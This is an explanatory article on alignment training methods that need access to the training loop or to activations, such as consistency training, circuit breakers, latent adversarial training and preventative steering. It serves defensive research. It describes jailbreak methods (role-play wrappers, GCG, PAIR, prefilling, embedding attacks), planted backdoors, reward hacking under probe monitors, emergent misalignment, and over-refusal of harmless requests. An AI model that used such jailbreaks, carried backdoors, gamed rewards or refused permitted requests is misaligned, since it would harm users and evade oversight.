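# Alignment methods that need the training loop or the model's internals, and when they are worth it

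## What makes an alignment method more than data?

AI alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of this work happens during training, when the developer adjusts the numbers inside the model. Many alignment methods supply material for training, such as sample answers, stories about well-behaved AI systems, or a program that scores responses. These are *data-only methods*, and a developer can add their material to the training it already runs. Other methods act on what the model computes internally, or on how training changes it, so the developer has to rewrite part of the training program. These methods need *deeper access*, which is the ability to change parts of the training step itself: the loss, the gradients, the optimizer, the activations or the architecture.

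### One training step

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers. Most language models are transformers. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes transformers as alternating between attention layers, which let each position in the text gather information from other positions, and feed-forward layers, which then process each position on its own.

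Suppose the training example is a request for bomb-making instructions, followed by the reply "I can't help with that." In the forward pass, the model's layers process this text in order, and the numbers they compute are called activations. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights change only during training. In a transformer, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token.

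The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. For a single token, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "can't" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6, whereas at 0.8 it would be about 0.2.

Backpropagation then works from the loss back through the layers and calculates the gradient, which tells, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Aalto University's *Training a Neural Network*, an introductory course page, stresses that this calculation leaves the weights untouched. A separate piece of code, the optimizer, changes them. In its simplest form it subtracts the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate $\eta$:

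$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \,\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial w}$$

With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The program then repeats this for the next examples, and this cycle is the training loop. Someone who supplies only examples controls what enters the loop but not what the program does with it.

### What developers already run

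Developers first pretrain a model on a large collection of text, then shape its behavior in post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three main methods in current post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and reports that recent systems increasingly combine several techniques in stages.

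Supervised fine-tuning is the step described above, applied to prompts paired with good answers.

Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a reward model.

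In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a reward model, a program that runs tests on code, or anything else that produces a score. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and rates each by how its reward compares with the rest of the group.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adapters, a way to fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training small matrices added to each layer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. An adapter changes which parameters the optimizer updates, but a developer who already fine-tunes with adapters can train on a new dataset without changing the code.

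### A scale of access

Alignment methods differ in how far into the training step they reach.

| What the method changes | Where it enters the training step | Does the developer rewrite code? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The text that goes into the forward pass | No |
| Reward or grader | The score for text that the model writes | No, if the pipeline accepts new graders |
| Loss on the outputs | The formula applied to the output probabilities | Only if the formula is new to the pipeline |
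| Loss on the activations | A formula that reads numbers inside the layers | Yes |
| Gradients or optimizer | The path from the loss to the weight changes | Yes |
| Architecture | The network itself | Yes, including the code that runs the finished model |

A method is reducible to data if the developer could get the same effect by adding files (documents, conversations, preference pairs, or prompts with a grader) to an unchanged pipeline. Whether this is possible depends on the developer, since a pipeline with no preference stage has nowhere to put preference pairs. It also depends on what counts as the same effect.

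### One goal at every level

Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's safety training. A typical one tells the model to play a boastful genius who never declines a question, then slips in a request for help with making an illegal drug. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to make the same models resist jailbreaks using plain examples, preference pairs and a loss on activations, which together cover half of the scale.

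Irpan and colleagues' data-only method, Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), wraps plain harmful requests in jailbreaks. They kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which gave between 830 and 1,330 examples depending on the model. They then used one pass of supervised fine-tuning to train the model to answer each wrapped request with its own refusal of the plain one. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the model to do what its safety training should prevent) fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on the ClearHarm test set. The model also refused noticeably more harmless requests that merely look harmful. Irpan and colleagues expected that mixing in examples of such requests, a standard practice, would correct this.

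An outside researcher would hand over the requests, the wrappers and perhaps finished refusals, but finished refusals can become outdated. When Irpan and colleagues trained against sycophancy (a model's habit of adopting the user's opinion), answers written by the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo gave worse results than the model's own fresh answers. With jailbreaks, answers from the previous generation of models sometimes did better and sometimes worse. It is therefore safer to hand over the prompts with an instruction to have the current model write the answers, which still requires no change to the training code.

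For reinforcement learning, the researcher would supply jailbreak prompts and a grader, which is a program that scores refusals. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, describes this arrangement, in which the customer uploads prompts and defines a grader, and the platform samples several answers per prompt, scores them and updates the weights. The guide warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task cannot improve this way. A model that complies with a jailbreak on every attempt never produces a refusal to reward. The researcher would also need to include harmless prompts, because a grader that only rewards refusal teaches the model to refuse everything.

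A method that uses **a loss on the outputs** requires the researcher to supply a formula as well as data. Thinking Machines lets customers of Tinker, its paid model-training service, write their own loss function. According to the company's *Custom Loss Functions*, this function receives the training data and the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens, and returns a single number. It never receives activations. Fireworks AI offers the same interface with the same limit.

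Thinking Machines' server runs the forward pass and sends the log-probabilities to the customer's computer, which calculates the loss and how it changes with each log-probability. The server then runs an ordinary training step with those numbers as token weights, which gives exactly the right gradient. This takes 1.5 times the computation and up to three times as long. Within any one step, a loss on the outputs is therefore equivalent to ordinary examples with a weight on every token, some possibly negative. But the weights depend on the model's current state, so the customer has to recompute them at each step, and a fixed file can't supply them. This method doesn't work at all for a loss on activations, because the gradient of such a loss starts in the middle of the network.

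**A loss on the activations.** Irpan and colleagues' second method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), uses the same pairs of prompts as BCT but asks for the same internal state where BCT asks for the same words. Writing $h_{t,l}(p)$ for the residual stream at token position $t$ and layer $l$ on prompt $p$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\,\lVert h_{t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h^{\text{init}}_{t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2\,\right]$$

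The second term comes from the model before training and stays fixed as the target. The average is over all layers and over the ending that both prompts share. Circuit breakers, which push activations on harmful content away from their original direction, also belong at this level. The researcher would hand over the prompts and new training code. A file of target vectors could not replace them, because the vectors have meaning only inside the model that produced them.

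Averaged over two jailbreak test sets, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 38.1% of the time after ACT and 5.7% after BCT, but the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests after ACT and only 75.5% after BCT. The two methods performed about equally well on sycophancy, so BCT's training data could replace the activation method there if only behavior matters. Their effects on the model's internals differed even for sycophancy. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, BCT made the activations on the paired prompts drift further apart, so a researcher who wants the internal state for its own sake cannot count on getting it by training on BCT's data.

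**Edited gradients.** Gradient routing restricts which weights each example may update. A developer could train a model on compliant answers to jailbreaks, confine what it learns from them to one block of weights, and then delete that block. The researcher would hand over labeled examples and code that edits the gradients between backpropagation and the optimizer step. That code has to fit the developer's network and the way it is split across machines, and an outsider knows neither.

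**A changed architecture.** The outside researcher might propose a network with an extra input that marks who wrote each token, so that a user's text would be harder to mistake for the developer's instructions. To use this design, the developer would have to train a model with it and keep the extra input in the software that serves users.

### Borderline cases

DPO changes the loss, yet for many developers it is a data-only method. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, its loss is

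$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. Everything in the formula is an output probability. When DPO was new, adopting it meant writing code. Now OpenAI lists "dpo" beside "supervised" and "reinforcement" as a setting in its fine-tuning interface, and a researcher with a DPO method hands over a file of pairs. Irpan and colleagues built theirs from material they already had: the model's answer to the plain request as the preferred one, and its answer to the jailbreak as the rejected one.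 A method can thus cross the line without changing at all, once enough developers have built the code for it.

A probe used as a grader is harder to categorize. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from a model's activations. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks with a loophole that earned reward without the intended work. In one arrangement, a probe scored each response between 0 and 1, a threshold turned the score into a yes or no, and a yes lowered the reward. In another, a larger language model read and judged each response. The training algorithm handles both graders the same way, since each delivers one number per response and no gradient flows through either. The language-model judge passes the test for reducibility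 because it needs only text. The probe fails it in any pipeline that gives graders only text, because the developer must record activations and someone must first fit the probe to activations from that very model, which an outsider without the weights cannot do. Adding a probe as a grader still requires a much smaller code change than adding a loss on activations.

Training examples can also come from a model whose internals someone has altered. A researcher might add a vector to an open model's activations so that it answers more honestly, then collect and publish the answers. For a developer who trains on those answers, this is a data-only method, because someone else did all the work on internals. It takes an experiment to find out whether training on the answers reproduces the effect. If the examples have to come from an altered copy of the developer's own model, the developer needs access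 to that model's activations while generating the data, but can leave its training code unchanged.

### Why the line matters to outsiders

Much alignment research happens outside the few companies that train the most capable models, and outsiders know little about the training pipelines they hope to influence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' openness out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the most opaque areas. Outsiders even have to guess the order of the training stages. Cam, in *Cam's Shortform*, thought some preference training probably happens early in post-training, but could not tell how much, or how much more comes later.

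Outsiders are also losing ways to run their own experiments. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never used its self-serve fine-tuning have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and no customer will be able to create a new job from January 6, 2027. A researcher who wants to know what a dataset does to an OpenAI model will then have to persuade OpenAI to run the fine-tuning.

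An alignment method that consists only of data is easy for other labs to try. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well. On questions about the scenarios in those documents, the models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without the documents. The method needs no change to the architecture or the training algorithm, and the group released its data. By March 2026, OpenAI had trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents, using an imitation of its production pipeline.

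OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative results. The documents shifted the model's answers on OpenAI's own multiple-choice questions. But on realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on stories of well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on stories of misbehaving AI. The trial was not an exact repeat, since OpenAI used the documents only in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and left out safety training. OpenAI said it chose midtraining because changes there are easier to make safe than changes to pretraining, and so "more likely to be adopted".

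## How do circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work?

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training are based on the same explanation of why jailbreaks succeed. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves its ability to answer them largely intact, so a prompt that avoids triggering the refusal still gets the harmful answer. Developers can train against each jailbreak they find, but attackers keep finding more. Circuit breakers disrupt the activations that accompany harmful text, whichever prompt led to it. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations that would make it misbehave, and trains it to behave well despite them.

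### Representation rerouting

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses "circuit breakers" for a family of techniques. The one it tests, representation rerouting, needs two sets of text and two copies of the model.

The harmful set contains harmful requests with answers that comply, all written by a model without safety training. Llama-3 refuses most plain harmful requests, so its activations on them may not be the ones that produce harmful text. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers with the request removed. In their Llama-3 tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. The retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should not change: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, extra examples of refusals.

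One copy of the model stays frozen. The other receives low-rank adapters, and training changes only these. At every step, the program runs the same texts through both copies and reads the residual stream at chosen layers. Write $h$ for a vector from the copy in training and $h^{\text{orig}}$ for the matching vector from the frozen copy. On the harmful set, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h \cdot h^{\text{orig}}}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h^{\text{orig}}\rVert}\right)$$

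The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss stops driving the vectors apart once they are at right angles. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two vectors, $\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h - h^{\text{orig}}\rVert_2$. This is similar to the activation loss that Irpan and colleagues used to keep a model's activations steady under jailbreaks.

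The balance between the two losses changes during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Nearly all the weight is on the rerouting loss at the start, but by the end both losses have a weight of $\alpha/2$. Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps with batches of 16 examples, and set $\alpha$ to 5 for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B. They read activations at layers 10 and 20 of the 32 and put adapters in every layer up to the 20th, so the layers above kept their original weights.

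### One rerouting step in numbers

At step 30 with the Llama-3 settings, the weight on the rerouting loss is 10 × (1 − 30/300) = 9, and the weight on the retain loss is 10 × 30/300 = 1. Suppose activations had only two dimensions.

For a token in a harmful answer, the frozen copy computes (5, 0) and the copy in training computes (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 20/25 = 0.8. For a token in an ordinary conversation, the frozen copy computes (2, 1) and the copy in training computes (2.6, 1.8), so the distance between them is 1. With a weight of 9 on the similarity and 1 on the distance, the total loss is 9 × 0.8 + 1 × 1 = 8.2.

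The optimizer changes the adapters, which in turn moves the vectors. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the optimizer as moving the vectors directly, with a step size of 0.5. The gradient of the cosine similarity at (4, 3) is (0.072, −0.096), or (0.648, −0.864) after multiplying by the weight of 9. Subtracting half of this from (4, 3) gives (3.676, 3.432), and the similarity falls to 0.73. For the ordinary token, the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so the same step size moves its vector to (2.3, 1.4) and halves the distance to the frozen copy's vector. The total loss is now about 7.1.

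After enough steps, the harmful vector might reach (0, 6), where the rerouting loss is zero. The loss doesn't constrain the vector's length, and Zou and colleagues observed that the vectors often became much longer on harmful text.

After training, the model tends to break off into meaningless text. When the researchers started Llama-3's answer with the opening of a drug recipe, the model's activations had already turned away from their original direction before it wrote its first token. When the prompt spelled the drug's name "m-e-t-h", Mistral's activations changed only after it had begun to write.

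**The rerouting loss** is the step that no dataset can express. The harmful and harmless texts are ordinary files, and a developer could imitate the changing weights on the two losses by changing the mix of examples over time. But a training example specifies tokens that should become more likely, whereas the rerouting loss specifies a direction for the activations to avoid at layers 10 and 20, relative to a frozen copy of the same model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful set would do the opposite and teach the model to write the harmful answers. The retain loss has a closer equivalent in data, because fine-tuning on good answers also preserves behavior, though it does not hold the activations in place.

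### What the original experiments found

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using both the plain requests and nine kinds of attack. One attack, GCG, uses gradients to find a string of odd-looking tokens to append to the request. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until one version works. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, with words such as "Sure, here's". The embedding attack optimizes the vectors that enter the first layer, which requires access to the model's weights.

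They also tested a version of Mistral-7B trained with R2D2, an adversarial training method that generates GCG attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. The table gives attack success rates in percent and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Mistral with R2D2 | Mistral with rerouting | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3 with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
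| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did better than rerouting against GCG, the attack it trains on, but prefilling still succeeded against it almost half the time. Rerouting used no attacks in training and lowered the success rate of all nine attacks. It also had little effect on capability, as measured by six knowledge and reasoning tests. Mistral's average stayed at 65.4, and Llama-3's fell by half a point to 68.3. On 500 harmless requests from real users, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

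The group then applied rerouting to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that also takes images, and tested it on 133 harmful requests with pictures. An attacker who optimized the picture's pixels got the original model to comply 91.0% of the time. A system prompt asking the model to be safe did not help (96.2%), while rerouting reduced the rate to 14.3%. Scores on two tests of image understanding barely changed.

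To test agents, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions that involve calling software functions, such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3 complied with 58% of them before rerouting and 8% after. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with the name of the function, the rates were 82% and 14%. The model's score on an ordinary function-calling benchmark rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

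One comparison suggests that a probe can provide part of the benefit without changing the model. The probe was trained on the same two sets of text, and generation stopped whenever it flagged a token. Over five settings, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 6.8% of the time with the probe and 3.1% with rerouting. The test favored the probe because the attackers did not know it was there.

All these figures date from 2024 and cover single-turn conversations, and other researchers have since designed attacks specifically for circuit breakers. Protection also depends on which harms the training data covers. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category and often weaker outside it, especially when the category was narrow, such as cybercrime.

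### Latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, then trains the model to handle them. The search is slow for language models because text consists of separate tokens, which a program can't adjust slightly in the direction of a gradient. It can adjust activations this way because they are continuous numbers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) searched for changes to the activations, rather than the input, that make the model fail.

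Split the model at some layer, and let $f_\theta$ be the part below it and $g_\theta$ the part above. For an input $x_i$ with correct output $y_i$, the method solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner part looks for the disturbance $\delta_i$ that makes the correct output least likely. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct output anyway. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Without it, the disturbance could swamp everything the lower layers had computed about the input, and no weights could recover the correct output.

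Casper and colleagues use disturbed activations as a stand-in for inputs that nobody has found yet, such as new jailbreaks or the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behavior that someone has planted in the model). They are not trying to defend against people who can edit activations. No input could produce some of the disturbed activations, so the model also trains against failures that could never happen.

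The method's results were strong for images and weaker for language. On an image classifier, it improved the trade-off between normal accuracy and resistance to new attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. On a text classifier, the margin was about 1%. On Llama-2-7B, it removed planted backdoors better than adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings of either method strengthened the backdoors. The researchers also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer and saw no principled way to choose the bound.

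In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the inner search a specific goal. Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$, and the search tries to find a disturbance that makes the model produce $\tilde{y}$. It disturbs only the prompt's token positions, because the search and the weight update use different answers. Disturbing several layers, each with its own bound, usually worked better than disturbing one.

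### One round of training

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, list a full configuration for this targeted version. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < 6}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

A round of training goes as follows:

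1. The program takes a batch of harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer.
2. It adds a disturbance to the residual stream in four places: at the embedding (the input to the first layer) and at layers 8, 16 and 24.
3. With the weights fixed, it uses backpropagation to change the disturbance so that the harmful answer becomes more likely and the refusal less likely. It does this 16 times. If the disturbance grows longer than 6, the program shrinks it back to the bound. In two dimensions, (6, 8) has length 10 and would shrink to (3.6, 4.8).
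4. With the disturbance still in place, it takes four gradient steps on low-rank adapters in the opposite direction, so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

Assogba and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps. Afterwards, the model runs without any disturbance.

**Adding the disturbance during the forward pass** is the step that can't be done with a dataset. Without it, step 4 is refusal training. The prompts and refusals are ordinary data, and the term that makes harmful answers less likely is a loss on the outputs, which services such as Tinker can already handle. The disturbance has no equivalent in text, because in general no prompt would produce the disturbed activations. The program also has to search for new disturbances as the weights change. In adversarial training on text, by contrast, a researcher can save the strings that GCG finds and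 supply them as a file, even if they gradually become outdated.

### How well latent adversarial training works

Sheshadri and colleagues compared plain refusal training with refusal training under disturbances at the embedding and four later layers. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of prefilling fell from 48.8% to 13.5% with plain refusal training and to 6.8% with disturbances. For GCG, the rates were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time against the original model, 14.3% after plain refusal training and 3.3% with disturbances. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Much of the gain against prefilling and GCG came from the refusal data, but that data alone did not help against PAIR.

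The method made a larger difference with backdoors. The group took five models with planted triggers and trained them with DPO to prefer harmless answers, without using the triggers. A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one trigger, the score was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with disturbances. DPO with disturbances worked far better than DPO alone for all five triggers. Adding disturbances also helped models forget dangerous biology and hacking knowledge, and slowed their relearning of it under further fine-tuning.

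Assogba and colleagues ran circuit breakers and latent adversarial training on four newer models as baselines for their own method, which steers a model after training. They scored safety against twelve jailbreaks, where 100 means no attack gets useful harmful content. IFEval measures how well a model follows harmless instructions, such as a required format.

| Model | Safety: original | Safety: circuit breakers | Safety: latent adversarial training | IFEval: original | IFEval: circuit breakers | IFEval: latent adversarial training |
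|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 83.2 | 91.3 | 65.7 | 46.3 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 35.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 86.2 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 |

Latent adversarial training made three of the models very hard to jailbreak, but all three became much worse at following instructions. The fourth, Qwen, kept nearly all of its ability, but its safety improved least. Assogba and colleagues describe one configuration for all four models, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable bound in every experiment. Some of the damage may therefore come from settings that did not suit the model. Developers would still need to tune the method on each new model.

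Assogba and colleagues' comparison is too harsh on circuit breakers because it measures fluency on harmful requests, where rerouting is supposed to turn the answer into nonsense. They conclude that circuit breakers generally did worst, since fluency fell close to zero on three models. On IFEval, which is a fairer measure, circuit breakers did serious damage to the two Gemma models and almost none to Llama and Qwen. These models also needed 500 training steps instead of the 150 in Zou and colleagues' original recipe.

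### Training on personality statements

Latent adversarial training normally needs thousands of harmful prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people" and "I hold a grudge". The model learns to answer each one with "I do not agree with this statement", while the inner search looks for disturbances that make it agree. The bound, the 16 search steps and the four weight updates are the same as in the round above. The standard version in the paper's comparison used 4,947 harmful prompts, plus 165,297 harmless ones to preserve ability.

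After 30 steps on Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate was close to zero for plain harmful requests and for five kinds of jailbreak, and scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic changed little. The standard method took 100 steps to bring the success rate of plain requests down to about 5%. On Mistral-7B, eight steps reduced attack success by 82% on average. GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3%, but plain requests still worked 33% of the time and PAIR still worked 25% of the time.

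A model can also resist attacks by refusing nearly everything, so Merzouk and colleagues tested 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the version trained on personality statements refused 66%, and the version trained with the standard method refused 99%. This advantage over the standard method may not be general. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on Llama-3-8B, with 45 positive and 21 negative statements. Their model refused 97.3% of the same harmless requests, compared with 99.6% for the standard method. Their default version also gave little protection on Llama-2-7B, where GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%.

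It is unclear how much the content of the statements matters. When Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with the bad traits, it became easier to attack than the original model on most tests. Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements could all eventually produce low attack success rates, but only with a severe loss of ability. That loss may explain the difference, since a less capable model could give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer competent answers of any kind.

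The method depends on disturbing the activations as well as on its data, which is only 66 short statements. Merzouk and colleagues found that attack success fell steadily as they raised the bound on the disturbance, with little further gain above 1. This suggests that the disturbance contributes much of the effect and that fine-tuning on the statements alone would achieve less. Running the same training without the disturbance would test this directly.

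### Low-rank versions

Most of the computation in latent adversarial training goes to the inner search, which runs the model forward and backward many times before each weight update. With eight search steps, the search takes about two-thirds of the computation, according to He, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They reduced the computation in two ways and tested the result on language models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam.

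To reduce the computation needed for the search, they ran it on a copy of the model without the quarter of feed-forward neurons that mattered least to the loss, then applied the disturbances they found to the full model. Removing half the neurons from the copy made the defense ineffective. On Pythia-1.4B, a small model, GCG succeeded 33% of the time after training with a quarter of the copy's neurons removed and 89% of the time with half removed.

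To make the update cheaper, they froze the whole model and trained only a small correction to the residual stream at one layer. The correction changes the vector $h$ only within a few directions, given by the rows of a matrix $R$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$, which together averaged 0.0118% of the model's parameters. The correction has to cover a stretch of tokens at the end of the text. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. The correction was also much less effective in a late layer.

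The two changes cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average but reduced robustness. On a Llama-3.1-8B model that classifies film reviews, GCG succeeded 97% of the time without a defense, 2% after full latent adversarial training and 15% after the modified version. On Qwen-2.5-3B, appending random tokens succeeded 38% of the time against the modified version and 6% against the full method. He and colleagues leave tests on models that write free text to future work. Their version also requires more work from the developer, because the correction stays in the finished model and the code that serves users has to change as well as the code that trains the model.

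## What does steering activations during fine-tuning achieve?

Fine-tuning a model on bad data from one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks too, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code.

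Two methods are meant to prevent such side effects by changing activations during training. Preventative steering adds a vector for the unwanted trait, and concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions. Both use vectors that stay fixed throughout training, unlike latent adversarial training, which searches for a new perturbation for every batch. Inoculation prompting has the same aim but changes only the training prompts, so comparing it with these methods is a good check on whether access to activations is necessary.

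### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream that separates responses with a trait from responses without it. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, give a full recipe. For sycophancy, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for sycophantic answers and the other for the opposite. GPT-4.1 also writes 50 questions likely to bring out the trait.
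2. The model answers each question ten times under each prompt.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence. The program keeps a pair of answers if the first scores at least 50 for sycophancy, the second scores below 50, and both are coherent.
4. At one chosen layer, the program averages the residual stream over the tokens of each kept answer, and then over the answers. It subtracts one average from the other:

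$$v = \bar h_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). The final vector is the average over the five pairs of prompts.

Adding this vector to the activations of a finished model makes its answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes them less so. But steering a finished model can badly damage its answers. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 different behaviors. As the steering strength increased, the trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 over all trials, compared with about 88 when the model was prompted to show the behavior instead. Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits and misaligned behavior, but much worse for imitating public figures,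 which requires knowledge as well as a disposition.

### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It uses the vector only during fine-tuning, and it adds the unwanted trait instead of subtracting it. On every forward pass, the program changes the residual stream at the chosen layer and at all token positions:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

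The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering vector $v$. The program then calculates the loss on the training answers and updates the weights as usual, but never changes $v$. After training, the developer uses the model without the vector.

A toy model shows why this can leave the weights without the trait. Let $a$ be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, and let $c$ be the amount that best fits the training data. With steering, the total is $a + \alpha$, so take the loss to be

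$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a + \alpha - c)^2$$

Its gradient with respect to $a$ is $a + \alpha - c$. Suppose $a$ starts at 0 and $c$ is 1. Without steering, the gradient is −1, and training raises $a$ until it reaches 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the gradient is zero because the vector alone already fits the data. So $a$ stays at 0, and the trait disappears when the vector is removed. A real network can fit the data in many other ways, so the cancellation is only approximate.

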